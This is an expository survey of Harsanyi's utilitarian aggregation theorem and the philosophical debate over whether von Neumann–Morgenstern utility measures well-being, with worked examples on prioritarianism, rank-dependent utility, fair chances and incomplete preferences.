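A utilitarian ranks (9, 1) above (5, 4), and Harsanyi's rule ranks them the other way. We can derive Harsanyi's ranking without adding any utilities. By anonymity, (9, 1) and (1, 9) are equally good, so by strong independence a coin toss between them is as good as either. The toss gives each person an even chance of 9 or 1, which each finds as good as 4 for certain. By Pareto indifference, the toss is therefore as good as (4, 4), and so is (9, 1). By strong Pareto, (5, 4) is better than (4, 4), and therefore better than (9, 1).

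The result resembles prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Raising somebody from level 1 to level 2 adds 0.41 to the sum, while raising somebody from level 9 to level 10 adds only 0.16. But here the priority comes entirely from what is good for each person when facing a risk, whereas many prioritarians think that society should care more about the badly off than prudence alone would recommend.

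Neither anonymity, which the derivation above already uses, nor better comparisons between Ann and Bob would make the summed utilities measure well-being. Suppose Ann's VNM utilities are 1, 2 and 3 at well-being levels 1, 4 and 9. The two steps up are equal in utility, but the first is a gain of 3 in well-being and the second a gain of 5. Multiplying her utilities by a constant, or adding a constant, converts them into Bob's units but keeps the two steps equal. For this reason, *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves 2017) separates the problem of comparing gains between lives from Sen's problem of comparing gains within a single life.

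Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that Sen is right about this, but find the theorem significant because it connects two questions that seemed separate. If it is right to be neutral about risks to one's own well-being, society should add up well-being. If some caution is right instead, society should give priority to the worse off to exactly the same degree.

### What expected utility makes relevant

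Harsanyi answered that Sen would have us choose policies by maximising a sum of VNM utilities and then refuse to call those utilities welfare. He called this a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". He was right that the two of them could agree about every choice, since Sen's second speaker also maximises the sum of VNM utilities. But what the utilities measure matters in practice. Suppose a planner has good evidence, perhaps from research on happiness, that one policy leads to well-being levels of (9, 1) and another to (5, 4). A planner who reads Harsanyi's theorem as an instruction to add up well-being will choose (9, 1), which Harsanyi's axioms rule out in the square-root case.

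D'Aspremont and Mongin defend the use of VNM utilities more carefully. They concede to Sen and Weymark that each person's preferences already contain information about attitudes to risk, and that any function representing those preferences therefore contains it too. But VNM utilities express it more directly. The standard Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion is −u″/u′, where u is the utility function. It equals 1/(2w) both for √w, where w is well-being, and for 2√w + 3, another VNM utility for the same preferences. We could also represent Ann's preferences by squaring the expected square root of her well-being. This function assigns the value w to a sure level w, so the formula gives zero, as if Ann did not mind risk. To get the right figure, we must first convert back to a VNM utility.

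D'Aspremont and Mongin combine this with their lemma that independence for society is equivalent to unit comparability. They reach their main claim, that VNM utilities provide the information about gains and losses that an observer who obeys expected utility theory needs. The claim has some force as a reply to Weymark, because it gives a reason to prefer one family of functions to all their transforms. It also explains why even a prioritarian who accepts Harsanyi's axioms must calculate with VNM utilities.

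But a quantity can be relevant to the social ranking without measuring well-being. In the square-root case, the observer needs the numbers 3, 1, 2.24 and 2 to rank the outcomes correctly, and these numbers combine how well off people are with how cautious they should be. D'Aspremont and Mongin acknowledge that the ethical content of their theorem depends on assuming that the observer considers only VNM representations, ranks lotteries by people's utilities alone, and satisfies independence. Sen's defender can reject the first assumption and accept the other two, or accept the first as a rule for calculating but deny that it is a theory of welfare.

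Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, returned to the claim that expected utility theory is purely ordinal, that is, concerned only with the order of options. He accepted that a proposal by John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of the theory that he and Sen had ignored, but found that the proposal gave no compelling normative reason to treat VNM utility as the measure of well-being.

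### A utilitarian benchmark

Sen remarked that Harsanyi had no independent concept of individual utility whose sum turns out to be social welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin respond by supplying one. They assume an observer who already ranks sure outcomes by total well-being, as Jeremy Bentham would have, with well-being measured on a scale defined without reference to risk. Ann's well-being and her VNM utility rank sure outcomes in the same order, but either may be any increasing function of the other, so the square-root case is still possible.

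The crucial premise, Assumption H, is that we can extend the utilitarian ranking from sure outcomes to lotteries in a way that satisfies the expected utility axioms and Pareto indifference. Fleurbaey and Mongin think Harsanyi could hardly reject this premise, since he imposed the same conditions on every social ranking. They also assume that well-being varies continuously and that people's levels can vary independently of one another.

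Let U be a VNM utility for the extended ranking, and let w₁ and w₂ be Ann's and Bob's well-being. The proof compares two formulas for U.

1. By the aggregation theorem, U is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's VNM utilities plus a constant. We can choose the scales so that U = b₁u₁(w₁) + b₂u₂(w₂).
2. On sure outcomes, U must give the same ranking as total well-being, so U = f(w₁ + w₂) for some increasing function f.
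3. Raise Ann's well-being by one unit while Bob's stays the same. By the second formula, the change in U depends only on the total they started from. The same total could have come from a lower level for Ann and a higher one for Bob, so the change in U does not depend on Ann's own starting level.
4. By the first formula, the change is b₁ times the rise in Ann's VNM utility. That rise is therefore the same wherever she starts. The same holds for steps of any size, so by continuity her VNM utility is a multiple of her well-being plus a constant. The same argument applies to Bob.

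The last part of the theorem concerns observers with no prior commitment to utilitarianism. If their ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms and Pareto indifference, then by the aggregation theorem a weighted sum of VNM utilities represents it, and these utilities now measure well-being. Strong Pareto makes the weights positive, but they may still be unequal. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept this because they regard measurement as the decisive stage.

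In the square-root case, Assumption H is false. A utilitarian finds (9, 1), (1, 9) and (5, 5) equally good. The first two judgements force equal weights on the VNM utilities of Ann and Bob, and with equal weights (9, 1) scores 4 and (5, 5) scores 4.47. Utilitarians can still extend their ranking to lotteries, but only by giving something up:

- They can maximise expected total well-being. Compare 4.5 for everyone with an even chance that everyone gets 9 or everyone gets 1. The gamble has the higher expected total, 10 against 9, yet Ann and Bob are both better off with the sure thing, because √4.5 is about 2.12 and the gamble is worth 2. This breaks the Pareto principle.
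- They can replace each person's prospect with the sure level that is exactly as good for that person, and add up those levels. This respects Pareto. But a coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) then scores 4 + 4 = 8, while each outcome scores 10, so a mixture of two equally good options is worse than either. This breaks strong independence.

Fleurbaey and Mongin see two ways to escape their conclusion. One is to hold that Assumption H is irrelevant to utilitarian ethics, but they know of no utilitarian who would say so. The other is to object to expected utility or to the Pareto principle for lotteries, which they call a weighty objection but a different one from Sen's. A prioritarian can escape in a third way, by holding that the correct social ranking satisfies both expected utility and the Pareto principle, observing that a ranking by total well-being cannot, and concluding that total well-being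 is the wrong criterion. The prioritarian then rejects Assumption H without rejecting anything that Harsanyi assumed about the correct ranking.

The theorem therefore shows that utilitarians who accept Harsanyi's conditions for lotteries must also accept that VNM utility measures well-being. For others, Assumption H is too close to the point in dispute. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that none of their premises alone implies that VNM utility measures well-being, unlike an earlier proposal of Mongin's that linked differences in VNM utility directly to differences in well-being. That is true, but given their other assumptions, H holds exactly when each person's well-being on the observer's scale is also a VNM utility for that person. If it is, the expected total satisfies both conditions, and the proof above establishes the converse.

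### Whether well-being has a scale of its own

The square-root example supposes that a well-being of 9 is nine times as far from zero as a well-being of 1. Greaves questions whether such numbers meant anything definite before decision theory. A word can have a clear meaning in some comparisons but not in others. People can tell which of two cubic boxes is bigger, but whether one is twice as big depends on whether this means twice the side, face area or volume, and ordinary usage does not decide. Similarly, "mass" in Newton's physics could refer to either rest mass or relativistic mass in relativity. Modern textbooks choose one, and this is not regarded as changing the subject.

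Greaves applies this to "well-being" in the writings of the early utilitarians. If the word already referred to a scale that matches VNM utility, Harsanyi proved a weighted form of their doctrine. If it referred to some other scale, he refuted their doctrine. If usage left the scale open, there was no definite doctrine to prove. In that case, Harsanyi made the term more precise, as the textbooks did with "mass", and showed that weighted utilitarianism is true on this reading. Greaves thinks Harsanyi should have explained that he was doing this, but that Sen has no other substantive complaint.

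Greaves argues that the second possibility is the least likely, using a common philosophical account of how words get their meanings. On this account, a word refers to whatever best fits how people use it, with a preference for natural quantities over contrived ones. People use "well-being" for how much a change matters to someone, and VNM utility, which comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking, must bear some reasonable relation to that. A count of distinguishable grades of pleasure, or the firing rate of some type of neuron, might not. An arbitrary transform of VNM utility looks contrived. Greaves calls this case sketchy and inconclusive, and holds that the dispute is about words whichever possibility is correct.

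The same argument counts against Fleurbaey and Mongin. Their theorem needs a well-being scale that is definite independently of VNM utility. If there is none, Greaves says, their additional functions are "just so much uninterpreted mathematics".

Sen's defenders can reply that the alternatives are better than Greaves allows. Greaves knew of only three attempts to specify a scale independently of VNM utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list three more, none of which assumes that well-being is pleasure. The first asks how many people's smaller gains would balance one person's larger gain, but it takes for granted that well-being should be summed. The second asks how long a life in one state would be as good as a year in a better one, and health economists use a version of it. If two years in state s are as good as one year in good health, s counts as ½ on a scale where good health is 1 and a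 neutral state is 0. Yet the same person might give up a year in s for a gamble between a year in good health and a year in the neutral state only if the chance of good health were at least 70%, which makes the VNM utility of s 0.7. The third asks whether moving from a to b is a greater improvement than moving from c to d. With enough such comparisons, we can assign numbers to outcomes without mentioning probability. But the second method assumes that well-being adds up over the years of a life, and the third takes for granted the comparisons of differences that Greaves suspects are indefinite.

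If several scales are admissible, a prioritarian can also make "well-being" more precise by adopting a scale on which VNM utility is concave, meaning that each further unit of well-being adds less utility. The theorem then supports the priority view. Greaves can accept this and add that the two sides now rank lotteries the same way, so they no longer disagree about anything. This defence of utilitarianism is uncomfortable for a classical utilitarian, because the claim that well-being should be summed then has no content that a prioritarian must deny.

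### Caution about well-being

The strongest reply to Greaves is that making a term more precise must not overturn claims that are already settled, and it seems to make sense to say that someone is cautious about well-being itself. Nobody can be cautious in this sense on the VNM scale, because its numbers are assigned in a way that rules such caution out. Broome calls the assumption that makes the two scales agree Bernoulli's Hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli. It states that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as high. A certain well-being of 4 would then be exactly as good as a fair coin toss between 8 and 0. Broome finds this implausible at first sight, but he still uses the hypothesis to define amounts of well-being because he thinks we have no clear prior concept of them.

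Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an argument for the hypothesis that does not make it true by definition. Given Harsanyi's premises and anonymity, everyone's VNM utility is the same function of well-being, up to a constant. It follows that only one attitude to risks in well-being is correct for everybody, which they find incredible. If there must be only one, risk neutrality seems to stand out because it treats gains and losses symmetrically. The argument is weak. Everyone's utility could instead be the square root of their well-being, and many people think that a loss of well-being matters more than an equal gain. Someone who finds it incredible that only one attitude is correct might also take this as a reason to doubt the premises.

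Dietrich (2025), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, develops Sen's side of the debate, arguing that VNM utility combines a person's welfare with their attitude to risk in welfare. Dietrich proposes a different measure, which captures how intense a person's gains and losses are but requires only ordinal evidence, such as choices or people's own reports of when they are better off. This answers the suspicion that any scale other than VNM utility must rest on introspection. With the new measure, Harsanyi's theorem supports prioritarianism, but Dietrich instead proposes a "risk-impartial" utilitarianism, in which society takes on the average of its members' attitudes to risk in welfare. Greaves could still treat the new measure as one more possible meaning of an indefinite word. But it would then have as good a claim as VNM utility to be the quantity that utilitarians add up, unless judgements about risk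 have some special authority over how much a person gains.

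## Aggregation from a single ranking of individual prospects

Sen and Weymark deny that VNM utility has to measure well-being. If they are right, classical utilitarians, who add up well-being, have no obvious reason to accept expected utility theory, as David McCarthy, Kalle Mikkola and Teruji Thomas point out in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (2020). Harsanyi called the extensive use of expected utility a "very crucial ingredient" of his theory, but McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas prove a version of the utilitarian theorem without it. They start from the individual preorder, a single ranking of prospects that covers comparisons within and between lives. Given this preorder, three axioms determine how society ranks every pair of lotteries, even if the preorder violates all of completeness, continuity and independence.

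Harsanyi introduced interpersonal comparisons only after deriving the weighted sum. A 2017 working-paper version of *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* argues that they should come first. The aggregation theorem already assumes that society's ranking is complete, and it is hard to see what could justify that assumption without interpersonal comparisons. Anyone willing to add these comparisons at the end loses little by assuming them at the start, and can then ask whether social completeness follows from them.

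### The three axioms

The population is fixed and finite. An outcome gives each person a welfare state, so (9, 1) is the outcome with Ann at 9 and Bob at 1. Higher numbers are better, but for now the numbers are only labels.

Anteriority requires that L and L′ be equally good if every person faces the same prospect under both. Suppose a coin toss leads to (9, 9) or (1, 1) under one lottery and to (9, 1) or (1, 9) under another. Ann has an even chance of 9 or 1 under both, and so does Bob, so the two lotteries must be equally good. Anteriority is much weaker than Pareto indifference, which in the square-root case also makes a certain (4, 4) as good as either coin toss. Anteriority does not imply this, because a certain 4 is as good for each person as an even chance of 9 or 1 but is not the same prospect.

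Reduction to Prospects says that if two lotteries both guarantee that everyone ends up equally well off, society ranks them as the individual preorder ranks the prospects they give each person. Society therefore prefers a coin toss between (9, 9) and (1, 1) to a certain (4, 4) exactly when the individual preorder ranks an even chance of 9 or 1 above a certain 4. If the individual preorder leaves these two prospects unranked, society must leave the two lotteries unranked as well. Standard Pareto principles don't imply this last requirement.

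Two-Stage Anonymity is the condition that rearranging people within one branch of the first stage of a two-stage lottery makes no difference to how good the lottery is. Formally, for any lotteries L and M, any rearrangement σ of the people, and any rational probability α, the mixture αL + (1 − α)M is as good as α(σL) + (1 − α)M. Suppose a coin toss leads to (9, 1) on heads and (7, 2) on tails. Society must be indifferent to changing the heads result to (1, 9) and leaving tails alone. Ordinary anonymity requires indifference only when the two people are swapped on both sides of the coin, which gives (1, 9) on heads and (2, 7) on tails.

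Two-Stage Anonymity follows from ordinary anonymity and strong independence. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas want to do without independence, so they prefer to derive it from a principle they call Posterior Anonymity. This principle says that two lotteries are equally good if they give the same probability to every pattern of welfare, ignoring who is at which level. Both coin tosses in the last example give an even chance of the patterns "one person at 9, the other at 1" and "one at 7, the other at 2", so they are equally good.

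Neither principle implies independence. For example, an individual preorder can rank two welfare states as equally good but every gamble between them as worse than either. This extreme aversion to uncertainty violates even the weakest independence axiom, yet a social ranking can reproduce it while satisfying Two-Stage Anonymity.

### Averaging the prospects

For any lottery L, let p(L) be the average of the prospects that people face. With n people,

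p(L) = (P₁(L) + … + Pₙ(L))/n,

where Pᵢ(L) is person i's prospect. To average prospects, we average the probabilities they give to each welfare state. When a coin decides between (9, 1) and (7, 2), Ann has an even chance of 9 or 7 and Bob has an even chance of 1 or 2, so the average prospect gives each of the four levels a probability of ¼.

By the theorem, for any individual preorder, exactly one social preorder satisfies the three axioms. This social preorder ranks L at least as high as L′ if and only if the individual preorder ranks p(L) at least as high as p(L′). Society therefore prefers the coin toss above to a certain (4, 4) if and only if equal chances of 9, 7, 2 and 1 are better for a person than a certain 4.

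For two people, the proof takes four steps:

1. L is the same lottery as a half-and-half mixture of L with itself. By Two-Stage Anonymity, we can swap Ann and Bob in one of the halves. L is therefore exactly as good as a mixture of L and its swapped version.
2. In this mixture, Ann has a half chance of facing her original prospect and a half chance of facing Bob's. The same is true of Bob, so both now face p(L).
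3. Consider the lottery in which both face p(L) and always end up in the same welfare state as each other. By Anteriority, it is as good as the mixture, and therefore as good as L.
4. The same argument applies to L′. Society must then rank L and L′ as it ranks two lotteries that guarantee equality, and by Reduction to Prospects it ranks those as the individual preorder ranks p(L) and p(L′).

With more people, we mix all the rearrangements of L in equal proportions. Conversely, the rule satisfies the axioms because it depends only on people's prospects, it returns P when everybody faces P, and rearranging the people in one branch does not change the average.

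This proof has a similar structure to the earlier averaging proof for lists of utilities, but it averages probabilities rather than utilities, so the individual preorder need not be complete or continuous. It works wherever we can mix lotteries in rational proportions, so the theorem extends to cases where a set of probability distributions represents the uncertainty. A society whose members disagree about probabilities could use such a set, although they would have to agree on the set before aggregating.

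The proof does need many lotteries. Step 3 requires one that keeps Ann and Bob equally well off whatever happens, and no mixture of the town's three projects does that. Some of the required lotteries may not be feasible, because some people may be able to live very well only if others live very badly. The working paper replies that other theorems of this kind also rely on options that may not be feasible. The reply is fair, but it means that a critic can question the axioms by questioning what they imply about imaginary cases.

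The average of Ann's and Bob's prospects is also the prospect of someone with an equal chance of being either of them. Harsanyi's impartial judge is in this position, behind what John Rawls later called a veil of ignorance. Critics have asked why imagining that we don't know who we are should matter to ethics. The theorem derives the veil instead of assuming it, so one can accept the ranking without accepting the thought experiment. The derivation also shows that the ranking to use behind the veil is the same one that applies to Ann's and Bob's own prospects.

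### What society inherits

Harsanyi imposed the expected utility axioms on both individuals and society. In the new framework, imposing them on society is redundant, because the social ranking is complete if and only if the individual preorder is, and the same holds for strong independence and the usual forms of continuity.

If the individual preorder is complete, it ranks every pair of average prospects, so society's ranking of lotteries is also complete. Independence carries over too, because mixing L with M in some proportion mixes p(L) with p(M) in the same proportion. If such mixing never changes the order of prospects, it never changes the order of lotteries. Conversely, society's ranking of the lotteries that guarantee equality is a copy of the individual preorder, so if the individual preorder is incomplete or violates independence, society's ranking does too.

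If the individual preorder satisfies expected utility theory, with utility function U for prospects, then

U(p(L)) = (U(P₁(L)) + … + U(Pₙ(L)))/n,

because the expected utility of a mixture is the mixture of the expected utilities. Society therefore ranks lotteries by total expected utility, which equals expected total utility. When a coin decides between (9, 1) and (7, 2), and utility equals the level, Ann's expected utility is 8 and Bob's is 1.5. The total is 9.5, the same as the average of the two possible totals, 10 and 9. This is Harsanyi's conclusion, but strong Pareto and society's expected utility axioms are now results and no longer premises. The sum survives with strong independence alone, provided that utilities may be vectors.

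### Squared probabilities

The more unusual cases arise when the individual preorder violates independence, as in rank-dependent utility, a popular theory that Quiggin introduced in 1982. It starts from the worst level a prospect could lead to and adds each step up to the next possible level, multiplied by some function r of the probability of getting at least that higher level. Expected utility is the special case where r leaves probabilities unchanged. If r squares them, a fifty-fifty gamble between 5 and 0 is worth 0 + ¼ × 5 = 1.25, half its expected value.

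The theorem applies the same formula to society. Consider four people whose levels are certain. The average prospect gives each person's level a probability of ¼, so the worst-off person gets a weight of 1 − (¾)² = 7/16, and the others get 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, from second worst off to best off.

| Outcome | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| (5, 0, 1, 1) | 7 | 0.81 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.25 |
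| (5, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 0.31 |

Society prefers the first outcome to the second, but the fourth to the third. In both comparisons, the first two people are at either (1, 1) or (5, 0), and the choice does not affect the other two. The comparisons differ only in that the unaffected people are at 1 in the first and at 0 in the second. Society therefore violates separability, the principle that people whom a choice does not affect should not influence it. Without the unaffected people, society would choose (5, 0), which scores 1.25 against 1 for (1, 1).

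The individual preorder violates independence in the same place. A gamble between 5 and 0 is better than a certain 1. The gamble is still better if we mix both with an equal chance of 0, but worse if we mix both with an equal chance of 1. This is the pattern of the Allais paradox, in which people give up expected value for certainty but take the bigger gamble when neither option is certain.

Egalitarians explain such social preferences differently. On their view, the perfect equality of (1, 1, 1, 1) outweighs the larger total of (5, 0, 1, 1), but the last two outcomes are both unequal, so the larger total decides between them. In the theorem, the same ranking comes from caution about one's own prospects, without any concern for equality. Other choices of r produce other rules that economists regard as egalitarian. For example, if r is 1 for certainty and 0 for every lower probability, each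 prospect is worth its worst possible level, and society judges sure outcomes by the level of the worst-off person.

But actual attitudes to risk would not make society reliably egalitarian. The functions that best fit experimental data are S-shaped, and in a large enough population, such a function favours some transfers from fairly well-off people to even better-off people. Few people would endorse those transfers, which counts against the idea that our views about inequality simply reflect our attitudes to risk.

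### How Pareto brings independence back

Giving up independence means giving up strong Pareto too. Suppose Ann can take the fifty-fifty gamble between 5 and 0 or stay at 1, and Bob is at 1 either way. The gamble is better for Ann, by 1.25 to 1, and makes no difference to Bob. But if she takes it, the average prospect gives a probability of ¼ to 5, ¼ to 0 and ½ to 1, which is worth 0.81. If she declines, the average prospect is worth 1, so declining is socially better.

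McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas prove that this connection is general. Their three axioms make Pareto, separability and independence equivalent, as long as the axioms apply to populations of every finite size and people's prospects can vary independently. For example, suppose independence fails because p is better than p′, but a mixture of ⅖ p′ and ⅗ q is better than a mixture of ⅖ p and ⅗ q. In a society of five, let two people face p or p′ while the other three face q. The average prospects are these two mixtures, so society prefers the option with p′, which violates Pareto because that option is worse for two people and no different for the rest.

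This argument represents probabilities as shares of a finite population. Such shares are always rational numbers, so the argument establishes independence only for rational probabilities. This restriction hardly matters, because nobody has a plausible theory that satisfies independence for rational probabilities but violates it for irrational ones. The preferences in the Allais paradox, for example, already violate independence for rational probabilities.

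The result becomes simpler with a principle that McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas call Full Pareto, which adds a condition on incomparable options to strong Pareto. Suppose two lotteries are unranked for every member of some group, and everyone else is indifferent between them. If the members of the group all fare equally well under the first lottery, and all fare equally well under the second, then society must leave the two lotteries unranked. Without the requirement that the members fare equally well under each lottery, the condition would conflict with anonymity. If v and w are unranked welfare states, then (v, w) and (w, v) are unranked for both Ann and Bob, but anonymity makes them equally good because they differ only in who has which state.

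Full Pareto implies Anteriority and Reduction to Prospects, so together with Two-Stage Anonymity it yields the averaging rule. Applying Full Pareto again, to populations of suitable sizes, yields independence for rational probabilities, and with it a form of expected total utility. The premises include no axiom of expected utility theory. Anyone who rejects independence for individuals in a plausible way must give up either Two-Stage Anonymity or Full Pareto. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas give up Full Pareto in their main theorem. They leave the alternative of weakening Two-Stage Anonymity for later work.

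Opponents of expected utility can reply, as the working paper notes, that strong Pareto carries a hidden assumption about risk. They can still accept a weaker principle, that society should prefer one lottery to another if it gives everybody at least as high a chance of reaching every welfare level and gives somebody a higher chance of reaching some level. Ann's gamble does not meet this condition, because it lowers her chance of reaching welfare level 1. This reply weakens the objection, but society must still prefer that Ann decline a gamble that is better for her and no worse for anyone else, according to the ranking society itself uses.

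Another drawback is that society can prefer a certain outcome to a lottery even when it ranks every possible result of the lottery above that outcome. With squared probabilities and two people, society gives the worse-off person a weight of ¾ and the other a weight of ¼. The outcomes (−1, 3) and (−2, 6) both score 0, so both are better than (−⅛, −⅛). But a coin toss between them gives an average prospect worth −¼, so society ranks the coin toss below (−⅛, −⅛).

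This violates monotonicity, the principle that a lottery is better if it gives a higher chance of reaching a given standard and at least as high a chance of reaching every other. Most critics of independence accept monotonicity for individuals. If society must satisfy it too, in populations of every size, then a complete and suitably continuous individual preorder must satisfy expected utility theory. The critics would have to explain why monotonicity, as a principle of rational choice, applies to each person but not to society.

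Even those who accept these drawbacks keep some of the utilitarian structure. If the individual preorder is smooth enough, as in the example with squared probabilities, small changes to a lottery affect social value approximately as they would affect an expected sum of utilities. The utility function in this approximation is the same for everyone but depends on the starting lottery.

### Fair chances, equal outcomes and priority

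A coin is about to determine whether Ann and Bob are at 9 or 1. Three lotteries are possible.

| Lottery | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal outcomes | 9, 9 | 1, 1 |
| Fair chances | 9, 1 | 1, 9 |
| Ann wins | 9, 1 | 9, 1 |

The average prospect is an even chance of 9 or 1 in each case, so under the theorem all three are equally good. Many people disagree. In 1981 the economist Roger Myerson argued that society might prefer equal outcomes to fair chances, since the two people face the same risks in both but only equal outcomes guarantees that they end up equal. This preference violates Anteriority. The case for preferring fair chances to a certain win for Ann goes back, as Mongin notes, to a 1967 article by Peter Diamond. Both lotteries leave one person at 9 and the other at 1, but only the coin toss gives Bob a chance of 9. Preferring the coin toss violates Two-Stage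 Anonymity, because swapping Ann and Bob on tails turns one lottery into the other.

Changing the individual preorder cannot help either critic, since the theorem has the same implication for every such preorder. Diamond's example is usually taken as a reason to reject strong independence for society. But here society can be indifferent to fair chances however severely it violates strong independence, because Two-Stage Anonymity, a much weaker condition, is enough to rule out a preference for them.

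The critics disagree with the theorem only when there is risk. For a fixed population, any ranking of sure outcomes that ignores names is compatible with the three axioms, including rankings that look strongly egalitarian. Mononen's rule, which averages the lowest and the mean utility, also gives a weight of ¾ to the worse-off of two people and ¼ to the better-off, so it ranks sure outcomes exactly as the squared-probability society does. But Mononen applies the weights to people's expected utilities. Fair chances then score 5 and a certain win for Ann scores 3, while the squared-probability society gives both prospects 3.

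McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas regard indifference between the three lotteries as the core of Harsanyi's utilitarianism, and call every social ranking that their theorem allows "quasi utilitarian". They do not try to refute the egalitarians. In the working paper, they separate how society should distribute chances and outcomes from how good risky prospects are for a person, and hold that any view of one is compatible with any view of the other. They suggest that many judgements that seem egalitarian may express attitudes to individual risk. That is a useful warning about judgements of sure outcomes, but it does not explain away a preference for tossing a coin over giving the prize to Ann.

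The third objection comes from prioritarians. Suppose a certain 4 is exactly as good for Ann as an even chance of 9 or 1. A prioritarian who is more cautious on society's behalf than Ann should be on her own will say that the certain 4 is socially better, even if Ann is the only person. This violates Reduction to Prospects. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas find it very plausible that a one-person society should rank lotteries as they rank for that person, and here they seem to have the better case. The egalitarians can appeal to a relation between Ann and Bob that the averages leave out, but with no one to compare Ann with, the prioritarian has to say that one lottery is worse than another even though it is worse for nobody.

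### Dominance, and people who differ about risk

Other theorists have relaxed only part of expected utility theory. In *Two variants of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem*, Fleurbaey (2009) replaces the assumption that social value is an expected value with statewise dominance, which says that one lottery is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good in every state. One of his variants uses continuity. The other uses anonymity, strong Pareto, social completeness and expected utility theory for the individual preorder, and yields total expected utility. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas reach this conclusion without assuming social completeness or dominance. But dominance is appealing in its own right, and the squared-probability society violates it in the coin toss between (−1, 3) and (−2, 6). *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023)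 derives expected total utility from two dominance conditions, one over risky states and one over people, without assuming expected utility theory for anyone.

None of these results deals much with the possibility that Ann is comfortable with risk and Bob is not. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010) build a theory around it in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*. They return to Harsanyi's impartial observer, who does not know which person she will be, and distinguish two kinds of lottery. An identity lottery ("accidents of birth") determines who she is, and an outcome lottery ("life chances") determines what happens to the people in society.

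Their observer accepts Ann's preferences when she imagines being Ann, and Bob's when she imagines being Bob. Each person's preferences satisfy independence for outcome lotteries, and the observer's satisfy independence for identity lotteries. Harsanyi went further by assuming independence for mixtures of both kinds at once. Without that assumption, and given a condition that rules out unanimous preferences between outcome lotteries, the observer maximises

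z₁φ₁(U₁) + … + zₙφₙ(Uₙ),

where zᵢ is her chance of being person i, Uᵢ is that person's expected utility, and φᵢ is an increasing function that may differ from person to person.

Suppose that Ann and Bob both want a prize, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other, and that the observer has an equal chance of being either. If φ is the square root for both, giving the prize to Ann is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. Tossing a coin for it gives each person an expected utility of ½, so the toss is worth √½, or about 0.71. The observer therefore prefers the coin toss, as Diamond does. If φ is linear, both options are worth 0.5.

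Now let φ be the square root for Ann and linear for Bob. The observer is indifferent between being Ann with the prize and being Bob with it, and between being Ann without it and being Bob without it. But facing the coin toss has a value of 0.71 to her as Ann and 0.5 as Bob, so she would rather face it as Ann, who minds the risk less. Grant and colleagues show that φ is the same for everybody exactly when the observer does not care who faces such risks. It is linear for everybody exactly when she is indifferent between accidents of birth and life chances, and in that case she is a utilitarian.

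Harsanyi answered Diamond in 1975 by appealing to this indifference. He thought the "great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given every child an equal chance of being each person, so a further coin toss would add nothing. Grant and colleagues reply that his own acceptance principle counts against the indifference. If the observer must adopt Ann's attitude to the risks Ann faces, it is odd to treat a risk to Ann as interchangeable with a risk to Bob, or with the observer's own risk of being one or the other.

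The single-ranking theorem follows Harsanyi in merging the chance of being Ann with the chances that Ann faces. The resulting average prospect is then evaluated by a single ranking. According to the working paper, this is closer to Harsanyi's view that the same standards of rationality apply to individuals and to society. That is true, but it gives no reason to accept his view to someone who rejects it because people differ about risk.

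The individual preorder could reflect such differences if welfare states included a person's attitude to risk. It could then rank a gamble between a bold person's good and bad states above the same gamble for a timid person, even if the two good states are equally good and so are the two bad states. Strong independence rules this out, since it makes two gambles with the same probabilities equally good whenever their corresponding results are. A theorist who wants a single ranking to reflect differing attitudes in this way must therefore give up strong independence, and with it strong Pareto.

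## Dropping completeness

A theorist who gives up strong independence for individuals must also give up strong Pareto, but one who gives up only completeness can keep it. If the individual preorder satisfies strong independence but leaves some prospects unranked, averaging people's prospects still yields a social ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, though society cannot then rank every pair of lotteries.

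### Three sources of gaps

Ann may be unable to rank two goods, such as fame and love, even for herself. Ann and Bob may each have a complete ranking, but a gain to one may be only roughly comparable with a gain to the other. Or a complete ranking may exist, but the planner may not know enough about people's tastes and circumstances to work it out. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, give individuals' indecision and a planner's partial knowledge as reasons to allow incomplete preferences in social choice.

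Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them, and a small improvement to one option reveals the difference. If Ann were indifferent between fame and love, a little more fame would make the fame option better than love. If she still cannot rank the two after the improvement, they were not equally good. In an example adapted from *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, Ann has two scores for any bundle of fame and love. One gives ⅔ of a point per unit of fame and ⅓ per unit of love, and the other does the reverse. She finds one bundle at least as good as another only if both scores are at least as high.

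| Option | Score leaning to fame | Score leaning to love | Compared with one unit of love |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of love | 0.33 | 0.67 | – |
| One unit of fame | 0.67 | 0.33 | Unranked |
| 1.1 units of fame | 0.73 | 0.37 | Unranked |
| Two units of fame | 1.33 | 0.67 | Better |

The gap is limited, since two units of either good are better than one unit of the other. Someone who has a complete ranking but doesn't know what it is will also remain undecided after a small improvement, so the test can't distinguish an incomplete ranking from an unknown one.

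### Sets of utility functions

Ann's two scores form a multi-utility representation, a set of utility functions such that p is at least as good as q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected value. Danan and colleagues credit the general theorem to Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells (1998) and to Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004). With finitely many outcomes, a preorder on lotteries has such a representation if and only if it satisfies strong independence and a form of continuity suited to incomplete rankings. Under this condition, if each lottery in one convergent sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the limit of the first sequence is at least as good as the limit of the second. The ranking is complete exactly when a single function is enough to represent it.

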